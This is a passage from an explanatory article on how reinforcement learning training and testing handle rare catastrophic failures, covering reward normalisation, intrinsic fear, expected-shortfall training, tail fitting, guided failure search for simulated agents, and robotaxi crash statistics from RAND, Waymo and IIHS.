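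Many recent systems also rescale rewards within a group of attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose 16 deliveries all take the shortcut, and 15 earn 1 point while a train hits the other robot. The average reward is 1 − L/16. The robot in the collision is 15L/16 below that average, and each of the others is L/16 above it. The variance is therefore

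(1/16) × [(15L/16)² + 15 × (L/16)²] = 15L²/256,

and the standard deviation is √15 × L/16. Dividing the collision's deviation by this gives

(−15L/16) / (√15 × L/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.87.

The L cancels, so a loss of a million points gets the same score as a loss of one point. When a program divides by n − 1 instead of n to compute the variance, as some do, the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives −3.75. A lone disaster in a group of n attempts can score no lower than −√(n − 1), or about −32 for a thousand attempts.

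If all 16 deliveries succeed by the same route, their scores are zero and the group has no effect on training, a property that *F-GRPO* (2026) points out. In a mixed group with eight crossings, eight trips over the bridge and no collision, each crossing scores +1 and each bridge trip −1. When q is 0.5, their contributions add up to a push of 8 towards the shortcut. If one of the crossings ends in a collision, the total is a push of about 2 away from it. A group with a collision therefore counts about a quarter as much as a mixed group without one, and it occurs only once in 12,500 groups, so no value of L can reverse the overall push towards the shortcut.

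Normalisation keeps updates to a similar size across tasks with very different rewards, and it loses little information when an attempt can only pass or fail. *PearlVLA* (2026), which uses the method to train robots, describes the result as a biased substitute for the gradient of expected reward and uses it to rank attempts made from the same starting point. More information is lost when rewards are graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which can end up with much the same scores as a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In a test with language models, removing the division by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. For the railway robot, that change would restore the full loss, but also the enormous updates that clipping was meant to prevent.

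Clipping and normalisation produce a version of the fourth explanation that is easy to miss. The developer included the right penalty for a collision in the reward, but the training program removed most of it before it could affect the weights, and running more episodes can't restore it.

### Agents that forget a catastrophe

Even an agent that has met a disaster many times can stop avoiding it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The training program keeps past experiences in a buffer and trains the network on random samples from it. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, new experiences gradually push the old accidents out of the buffer. The estimates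 for dangerous actions can then drift upwards until the agent tries them again. A larger penalty for accidents doesn't prevent this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident.

Adventure Seeker is a very simple game built to show the effect. A player starts in the middle half of a hill and can step left or right, with some randomness in each move. The player earns more points per turn higher up the hill, but falling off the top or bottom edge ends the episode. A good policy only has to turn back before the top edge. The Q-network learned this quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always walking uphill. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a similar network settled into a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

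Lipton and colleagues' remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of moves. After each accident, the program stores the last few situations before it in a permanent danger list and earlier ones in a safe list. It trains the second network on equal numbers from each list, so accidents never become a negligible part of that network's training data. It then subtracts λF from the Q-network's target, where F is the estimated danger and λ is the weight of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, an agent that optimizes the altered reward with an accurate fear model earns an average reward at most λε below the best policy's.

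In Adventure Seeker, with λ at 40 and a warning of five moves, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a five-move warning was too short because the pole often could not be saved by then. With a warning of twenty moves, the agents far outperformed ordinary Q-networks.

The Atari results were more mixed. They counted each lost life as a catastrophe in three games:

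| Game | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | Fewer deaths and a higher score than the ordinary network |
| Seaquest | A higher score, but about as many deaths |
| Freeway | Rapid learning, while the ordinary network never scored |

The Freeway result is weak evidence about forgetting because the ordinary agent had no successful policy to forget. It explored at random and never reached the other side of the road. The fear penalty probably helped by giving the agent some guidance. In Seaquest the agent may have traded lives for points, as the researchers suggest, which would mean it took the loss of lives into account.

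Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole fit the second explanation, a loss too rare to show up enough in the sample, though here the agent's own success made the loss rare. But one experiment kept the accidents in the training data and sampled them more often, without adding a fear penalty, and this did no better than the ordinary network. Missing data therefore can't be the whole problem. The agent also seems to need a warning some moves before the accident, while it can still turn back.

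*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) returned to the idea, with agents that estimate their fear by recalling earlier interactions. Many policy-gradient learners have even less memory than a Q-network. *PearlVLA*, for example, uses each batch for one update and then discards it, so whatever it learns from an accident is stored only in its weights. The same training loop can also eliminate rare successes. Ramasubramanian and colleagues describe how training on average reward makes unusually good attempts less likely, until the model hardly ever samples them and can no longer learn from them. In their tests on making code run faster, models trained this way ended up copying the program they were given.

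### Training on the worst episodes

Training on expected shortfall makes the optimizer concentrate on bad outcomes, but it needs a lot of data. At the 1% level, the program learns from only 10 episodes in a batch of 1,000. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss of data efficiency at a factor of 1/α, where α is the share of episodes used.

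The standard version finds the return at the edge of the worst 1% and weights each episode by how far it falls below that cutoff. In the earlier railway batch, with 900 safe crossings and 100 trips over the bridge, the ten worst episodes are all bridge trips that score 0. The cutoff is therefore also 0, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. If delivery times vary a little, the result is worse, because the slowest bridge trips fall below the cutoff and the update makes the policy less likely to take the bridge. A batch with a collision pushes the policy in the right direction a hundred times more strongly than the ordinary gradient, but 99 batches in 100 don't contain a collision.

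Greenberg and colleagues found another difficulty, which arises even when the batch contains the disaster. In their Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point for each step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short route has the best average return, but the long route does better in the worst 5% of episodes. An ordinary policy-gradient agent met the guard often enough in training to account for these losses, and it still learned the short route because of its better average.

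The agent trained on expected shortfall should have learned the long route but didn't. It took that route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the program discarded them. In most updates, the worst episodes were those in which the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target. These all scored −32, exactly the cutoff, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can be very hard to escape. With 400 episodes per update, if a quarter of a policy's episodes tie for the lowest return, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in 10 million. This failure fits none of the four explanations, because the losses were in the data and the reward, but the program discarded the episodes that showed how to avoid them.

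Their remedy, CeSoR, learns from the whole batch at first and, over the first 80% of training, gradually narrows to the worst share. It also runs dangerous conditions, such as a guard who is usually present, more often than they naturally occur, and reweights the results by importance sampling. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent learns. The maze agent needed both parts. With gradual narrowing alone it took the short route, and with oversampling alone it got stuck like the standard version.

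Another test of CeSoR used a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks a new action, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain at least one. The standard version learned from only the worst 1% of episodes, or four in each batch of 400, and its tail results were worse than those of ordinary training. CeSoR reduced the expected shortfall of the cost by 28%, kept a larger distance from the leader, and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinary agent had. About 16 episodes in each batch included an emergency brake, so the ordinary agent did encounter them in training, and its accidents were probably a tradeoff for following closely.

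*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) found a similar weakness with very little data. It trained programs to defend a computer network, and counted an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded a threshold that indicated a coordinated attack on many machines. Programs trained on expected shortfall had a catastrophe in 9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for one ordinary method. The paper attributes this to training that was too short to produce enough varied episodes to reweight, which would make this a case of a loss too rare for the sample. The 1.5% reflects only three catastrophes in 200 episodes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Another version, with an explicit limit on operational costs, had no catastrophes in its evaluation but earned a lower average return.

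Developers can oversample dangerous conditions without changing the objective. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) presents a method that still maximises the ordinary average but lets a second program choose the simulator's settings before each update. Random episodes may never include, for example, a rare error in a robot's estimate of its position that can cause a collision. The second program learns from previous updates which mix of settings is likely to improve the policy most. To score the result, it runs the policy across the possible settings and weights each by its true probability. In the paper's experiments, the method worked better than computing the gradient over all settings with the correct weights. Like CeSoR, the method needs a developer who knows which conditions to vary.

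### Fitting a model to the tail

Where a simulator already produces some bad outcomes, a program can try to learn more from each of them. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate expected shortfall at the 99.9% level, where plain estimation uses only one episode in a thousand. At each update, their program generates losses with the current policy and chooses a threshold u, typically somewhere between the 80th and 99th percentiles. It then fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed u. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. For ξ above zero, the estimated expected shortfall is

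u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the share of losses above u divided by the share in the target tail. If 5% of losses exceed the threshold and the target is the worst 0.1%, then s is 50.

The program can calculate how this whole estimate changes with each weight in the network, so moderately bad losses affect the update as well as the worst ones. If the curve fits badly at every threshold it tries, the program uses plain expected shortfall instead.

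Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on hedging. A simulated trader has sold a call option, which pays out if a share now priced at 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days. Each day, a network decides how many shares to hold against that risk. The share price usually moves smoothly, but there is roughly a 2.5% chance that it jumps before the option expires, typically by about 50%. They trained two networks with the same design and data, one on plain expected shortfall and one on the fitted tail.

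They then compared the networks on 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, and on 3,000 further paths from the worst 0.1% of market outcomes, measured by how much the option would pay:

| Hedging loss | Plain expected shortfall | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths: largest loss | 50.09 | 48.80 |
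| Extreme paths: average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On extreme paths, the fitted tail cut the average loss by 43%. These paths make up only 0.1% of outcomes, so the overall average falls by less than 0.01, too little to show in the first row of the table. The training data contained jumps but few paths from the far tail, so this is a mild case of a loss too rare for the sample.

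Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that results on selected extreme paths don't show an equal reduction in risk across the whole market. Both networks were meant to minimise expected shortfall at the 99.9% level, and in four repeated training runs the two methods reached similar results on that measure after about 20 passes, though the fitted version got there faster and with less variation. The fitted version kept its advantage on extreme paths with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. Neither method improved steadily with more data, however, so a shortage of tail observations may not fully explain the difference.

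The estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With u at 10, σ at 4 and s at 50, raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the expected shortfall from about 45 to about 80. The program keeps ξ below 0.5, which rules out the heaviest tails. A curve that passes the test of fit may still be wrong further out, where there are no observations to check it against.

Extrapolating from moderate losses to extreme ones is most plausible when both have the same cause, as when a share price makes jumps of different sizes. On the railway, the worst results in a batch without collisions are slow deliveries. A curve fitted to those delays would predict only somewhat longer delays, because the data contain no sign of trains. To learn about collisions, the developer needs episodes with trains in them, or a way to search for failures after training.

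## Simulated robots and drivers whose failures random tests missed

A developer can also look for rare disasters after training by running the finished agent from random starting situations and counting the failures. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this search can take more episodes than the training did. They also found the same failures in far fewer episodes by learning from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent.

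### Two agents that rarely fail

One of their agents controls a simulated humanoid body whose only task is to stay standing. The agent earns more reward the higher the humanoid's head is. If the head drops below 70 cm, the episode ends with a large penalty and counts as a catastrophic failure. Each episode starts from one of about 60 million standing poses recorded from another trained agent. The researchers left out recordings that ended in a fall, so that the humanoid could recover from every starting pose.

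The other agent drives a car around an empty track in TORCS, a racing simulator. It earns reward for speed along the track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. The starting situation is the shape of the track, which the simulator generates at random.

Each agent trained for roughly 270,000 episodes, and the researchers took extra steps to make both reliable. Training the driver on sharper bends than it would face in the test cut its crashes about 20-fold. Showing demonstrations from another agent to the humanoid cut its falls about fourfold.

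The researchers trained five agents of each kind. The median humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester who runs 30,000 random episodes, about a tenth of the training budget, has a 76% chance of seeing no fall. After 300,000 episodes, the chance of having seen none is still 6.5%. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training.

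The comparison with training applies only to the humanoid. The median driver crashed once in about 1,000 episodes, so 3,000 random episodes have a 95% chance of including a crash. Those episodes amount to only about 1% of the driver's training.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester who knew which starting conditions were dangerous could skip most of these episodes. Uesato and colleagues train a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability that the agent fails from a given starting condition. Training it only on the fully trained humanoid would be impractical, because collecting even 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes.

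But the training log contains many falls from when the agent was worse at standing. For each episode, the log records how it started, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the program added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. The researchers discard the beginning of training, when the agent fails almost regardless of how the episode starts, and train the predictor on the rest. They then use it to predict the finished agent's failures.

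The method works best when the probability of failure is roughly the difficulty of the start multiplied by the clumsiness of the agent. A version of the agent that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples of difficult starts. The predictor's estimate of the finished agent's clumsiness may be far off, but this doesn't affect the search, which uses only the ranking of starts.

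To search for a fall, the program draws 10,000 random poses, runs the humanoid only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new draws until the humanoid falls. For the driver, it draws 1,000 tracks instead. Making new draws is safer because the predictor can be wrong about any one pose or track. If the predictor were perfect, repeatedly running the single most dangerous one would be fastest.

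The researchers also tried a simpler search, which reruns the starting conditions that led to failures in training. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each figure is the median of five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Search method | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Starts that failed in training | No better than random | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
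| Starts chosen with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The chosen poses made the humanoid fall in about one of every 33 episodes, or 3% of the time, so most of the poses that looked dangerous were survivable.

### Turning dangerous tests into a failure rate

This kind of search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they would happen in ordinary use. Importance sampling can estimate that rate by giving less weight to failures from starting conditions that are more common in the tests than in use.

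The tester still has to decide how strongly to favour dangerous starts. Let u be the share of a start in ordinary use, t its share in the tests and f its probability of failure. Each failure from that start has a weight of u/t, so the expected result per test is

Σ t × f × (u/t) = Σ u × f,

which is the true failure rate. The t cancels, so the estimate is correct on average for any choice of test shares, provided that every start that can fail has some chance of appearing in the tests. The choice of t affects only the noise, which depends on

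Σ t × f × (u/t)² = Σ u²f/t.

With the test shares adding up to 1, this sum is smallest when the derivative u²f/t² is the same for every start, which makes t proportional to u√f. A start that is 100 times as likely to fail should therefore get ten times as many tests, relative to how common it is. The program can do this by drawing random starts and keeping each one with probability √f, using the predictor's estimate of f.

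Suppose 1% of poses are risky. The humanoid falls from these in 1 episode out of 100 and never falls from the others, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The predictor correctly gives the risky poses a 1% chance of failure. It gives the others a chance of one in a million, because it can't rule out a fall.

The square roots are 0.1 and 0.001, so the program is 100 times as likely to keep a risky pose as any other. The other poses are 99 times as common, so risky poses make up about half of the tests. In 10,000 tests, about 5,000 start from a risky pose, and 50 of those end in a fall. Risky poses are about 50 times as common in the tests as in use, so the 50 falls count as one, and the estimated rate is 1 fall in 10,000. In 10,000 random tests, there would be one fall on average, with a 37% chance of none.

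Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes for the humanoid, and using the predictor reduced this to 15,000. For the driver, the number fell from 11,000 to 750. These reductions are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure, because estimating the rate accurately requires tests that cover all the ways the agent fails.

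The estimates can also help a developer choose which version of an agent to deploy. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so a tester could only choose among those at random. Tests guided by the predictor quickly eliminated the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

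The failure rate went up and down as training continued, so the last version was not the safest. The researchers think this happened because falls were rare in training by then, so training did little to prevent them. The humanoids in the table above are versions this method selected, which partly explains why they fall so rarely.

### When the finished agent fails in a new way

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how earlier versions failed. Suppose that late in training the humanoid learns a quick sidestep that usually helps it balance but always makes it fall from 1 pose in 1,000. Earlier versions stood safely in those poses, so the predictor estimates the risk of a fall from them at one in a million. The true failure rate is now 11 in 10,000.

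Of 1,000 guided tests, only about 0.5 are expected to start from one of these poses, so there is a 60% chance that none do. The tester then sees about five falls, all from poses where falls were predicted, and reports a rate of 1 in 10,000. This is 11 times too low, but nothing in the results looks wrong. If one test does start from one of these poses, its fall has a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000. The average estimate over many testers is correct, but most testers get one that is far too low. A thousand random tests would have had a 67% chance of including at least one fall.

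Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates some risks, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. In this example, 1,000 random tests would produce three or more falls only about 10% of the time, so the tester would usually keep the wrong figure. Still, even one fall from a pose with a low predicted risk should make the tester suspicious.

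The researchers also designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher estimates for poses unlike any in the log. That helps with unfamiliar poses, but not with the ones in this example, because the log contains plenty of them, all without a fall.

The assumption held up well in the experiments, where the researchers checked their estimates against 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the driver. This is strong evidence for these agents, but a developer who can run that many random episodes doesn't need the predictor.

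One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of the starting poses that had made it fall in training, but the predictor still quickly found new falls. The agent had learned to handle the earlier poses without overcoming its general weakness.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, tested the assumption more directly on three other agents, which park a car, keep a humanoid upright and drive using camera images. They took thousands of starts from each training log and reran them with the finished agent. The outcome changed for only 2.0% of the parking starts, 7.9% of the humanoid starts and 10.0% of the driving starts. But most starts were passes both times, and the picture is different for the failures. Their counts imply roughly these shares:

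| Agent | Logged failures that the finished agent passed | Finished agent's failures that the log recorded as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 59% | 57% |
| Driving | 38% | 44% |

These figures probably overstate how much the agents' weaknesses changed. The researchers ran each start once, and a start that causes a failure half the time will often give a different result even if the agent stays the same.

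A simple classifier trained on the logs could still partly predict the finished agent's failures. Given one start that failed and one that passed, it ranked the failed start as more dangerous about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the parking agent had to use target slots that were missing from the log, the figure fell to 43%, worse than guessing, so the ranking would have misled a tester who relied on it.

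### Searching for the worst maze

Uesato and colleagues tested only starts that the simulator could generate for ordinary episodes. Several of them also worked on a companion study that searched more widely, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues' *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. Its agents navigate three-dimensional mazes and reach human-level performance on average. A program repeatedly altered a maze's layout, using the agent's performance as a guide, to find layouts where the agent did badly.

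The agents failed to reach the goal even in some surprisingly simple mazes. When one agent failed in a maze, others tended to fail there too, including agents with very different network designs. This suggests that the weakness came from their shared training mazes rather than from the design of any one network. It also gives some support to the idea that related agents fail in related ways.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, point out that this search produces mazes that could not occur in training. Random tests with the training generator would never reveal failures in such mazes, so these failures fit the third explanation, a loss absent from the test conditions. The search also can't provide a failure rate, because these mazes have zero probability under the training generator. Someone has to judge how often similar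 mazes will occur in real use.

A search that finds no failures may have been too weak. DeepMind (2019) reported that many models look robust against weak attacks but fail against stronger ones.

### What later searches found

Biagiola and Tonella developed Indago, a search that uses a failure predictor to estimate risk. It takes one start, often a failure from training, and keeps changing it to raise the predicted risk, rather than choosing the most dangerous of many random starts. In tests on parking, humanoid and driving agents, Indago found 50% more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were more varied.

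The predictors didn't have to be very accurate to steer the search towards more dangerous starts. The parking predictor could do this even though, on a held-out part of the log, only 24% of the starts it flagged were real failures and it missed 83% of the failures.

Xu and colleagues object that a search that starts from known failures may just find them again. When they ran one such search on their driving agent, about 33 of the 37 failures it found in an average run were exact repeats from the training log. Earlier comparisons counted every failure, including repeats, so some of Indago's 50% advantage may come from finding known failures again.

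They then compared methods by the number of new failures in 50 tests. Random testing found an average of 0.5 for the parking agent and at most 4 for the humanoid. Choosing the most dangerous of 3,000 random starts, much as Uesato and colleagues did, found 2.7 and 14.3 with a group of ten simple classifiers. With DreamTest, which learns from the log to simulate whole episodes and predicts how each will end, the same selection found 6.6 and 21.5. (The driving results are harder to interpret. Random testing found less than one new failure in 50 tests, although the agent had failed on 12.8% of the starts the researchers reran.)

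These gains are far below the 3,100-fold improvement that Uesato and colleagues reported for their median humanoid, but the agents also failed much more often, which limits the possible gain. If an agent fails from 6.6% of random starts, as the humanoid in this comparison did, a search can be at most about 15 times as fast as random testing, even if every test it chooses finds a failure. The two later studies evaluated predictors and searches but did not use reweighting to estimate failure rates, so they don't provide independent evidence that such estimates are accurate.

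## Robotaxis and the miles needed to measure fatal crashes

Uesato and colleagues could check their failure rates against 20 million random episodes because a humanoid's falls in a simulation hurt nobody. The developer of a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, can't do that on public roads, where the most important failures kill people. Those failures are also very rare, with about one death for every 92 million miles that Americans drive.

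### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles it would take to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 people per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 crash deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles.

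Treat every mile as an independent trial. By the rule of three, n miles without a death put the death rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit equals the human rate when

n = 3/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to finish this test.

The number of miles required depends on how much confidence a regulator wants. The car industry sometimes uses 50% when it tests components, which would lower the requirement to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to about 422 million. The requirement also depends on the kind of failure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that robotaxis have an injury rate no higher than that.

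A single death is enough to fail this test, so even a good car can easily fail it. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, and one that is 20% safer has a 9% chance. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

### Why showing an improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and that its developer accepts that some fatal crashes will happen during the test. To show that the car is safer at all, the developer has to tell two similar death rates apart. Over 5 billion miles, there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the car's. The car's count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 (the square root of 43). For 95% confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, or about 11 deaths, which is the gap expected over 5 billion miles.

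That is still not enough for a reliable test, because the car has roughly an even chance of doing worse than its own average and missing the mark. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate the miles needed for an 80% chance of success. If h is the human death rate per mile and c is the car's, the requirement is

n = c × (2.487/(h − c))²,

where 2.487 is the sum of 1.645 and the 0.842 standard deviations that the 80% adds. For the car that is 20% safer, n is more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the fleet of a hundred. The gap between the two rates enters as a square, so a smaller improvement is far harder to detect. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

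Measuring the car's own death rate takes about as long. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²). At the death rate of human drivers, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

Large improvements can be shown in far fewer miles. The formula above works only for counts of about 30 or more, but an exact calculation is possible for smaller ones. If a car is 80% safer than human drivers, about 580 million miles is enough. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the car is safer. A car that is 80% safer has an 87% chance of getting that result.

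The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, but all these figures are based on a known, fixed rate. By the time a developer finished a test lasting decades, the human rate would have changed.

### Waymo's record, by severity

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now drives far more than RAND's hypothetical fleet. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March 2026, with over 4 million more each week. In September, the company reported a total of 271.3 million miles through the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

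For each type of crash, Waymo publishes the percentage reduction against human drivers and the number of crashes that this represents. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate counts behind the percentages:

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
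| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Through March, human drivers would have had about 50 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo's count was already three, which is 94% lower. It apparently had none in the next three months, when human drivers would have had about eight more over the same distance. Waymo's rates for each city imply that two of the three crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

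The difference between three serious crashes and 58 is convincing, even though three is a small count. With 95% confidence, the long-run average behind that count is between 0.6 and 8.8, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99%. With three more serious crashes, Waymo would still be about 90% below the human rate.

The choice of benchmark affects this comparison more than chance does. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same counties, including drunk and distracted ones, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and does not count a crash as a serious-injury crash if it can't get the report in time. But Waymo also does not correct the human figures for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes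 its own record look slightly worse by comparison.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three crashes in the record can have been fatal, apart from any that lack a police report. For each possible count, the table gives the highest death rate compatible with it at 95% confidence and the miles needed to bring that limit down to the human rate of 1.09.

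| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed to reach 1.09 with this count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

With no deaths, Waymo would have been about 3.5 million miles short of RAND's threshold at the end of June. At 4 million miles a week, it would cover that distance in less than a week. With one death, it would need to drive another 164 million miles without a second, which would take about nine months.

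A record without deaths would provide some evidence of safety even before it reached the threshold. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have about a 5% chance of driving 271 million miles without a death. A fleet that is 80% safer would have a 55% chance, making such a record about 11 times as likely for the safer fleet.

RAND's benchmark also doesn't quite fit a robotaxi fleet. It covers every kind of American road, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. It also divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so when two cars collide and one person dies, the miles of both cars are counted. A fleet that counts every fatal crash it has, whoever caused it, divides those deaths by its own miles only. The difference is large in Waymo's national figures for all crashes, which give 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. RAND's 1.09 is therefore probably too strict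 for a fleet that mostly collides with other people's cars.

Data on serious injuries might stand in for the missing data on deaths. Waymo points out that its cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, which removes some of the main causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

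This makes a large reduction in deaths likely, assuming that serious crashes are fatal about as often for robotaxis as for human drivers. A fault specific to the software could make that assumption false. For example, a fault that sends cars through freeway closures at 65 mph might cause hardly any injuries for years and then kill several road workers at once.

### A check by the insurers' institute

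The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

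According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes by self-driving vehicles on public roads met that standard. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Other companies didn't publish enough mileage for a comparison.

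The results differed widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo was beginning limited operation. The Austin sample was too small to show that the cars were worse there. By June 2026, when Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city, it reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. That is a different measure, but it suggests that the higher rate in Austin came from the small sample.

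For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent, because IIHS relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Crashes in which another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car, which Waymo's software can do less to prevent, were 40% less frequent.

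TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists several limits of the study. The cars drove mainly on city streets and kept off highways. Highways have fewer crashes per mile, so leaving them out may have made Waymo's crash rate look worse. But crashes at city speeds are less severe, so the study can't show how the cars would do at 65 mph. The study also compares Waymo with the average human driver, which is a low standard because the average includes people who are tired or drunk. IIHS itself cautioned that the findings might not hold in places where Waymo launches later, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

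### New roads, floods and construction zones

Developers approve a self-driving system only for certain roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. The miles its cars drive are evidence about the conditions they drove in. When the developer extends the domain, the old miles still count towards the total, but they provide little evidence about the added conditions.

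Freeways are the clearest example. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. The human benchmark on its safety page excludes freeways because, Waymo says, it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its researchers have prepared for one by calculating human crash rates for freeways and surface streets separately (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025). If Waymo had driven 5 million freeway miles without a death, the upper limit on its freeway death rate would be 60 per 100 million miles, or 55 times RAND's benchmark.

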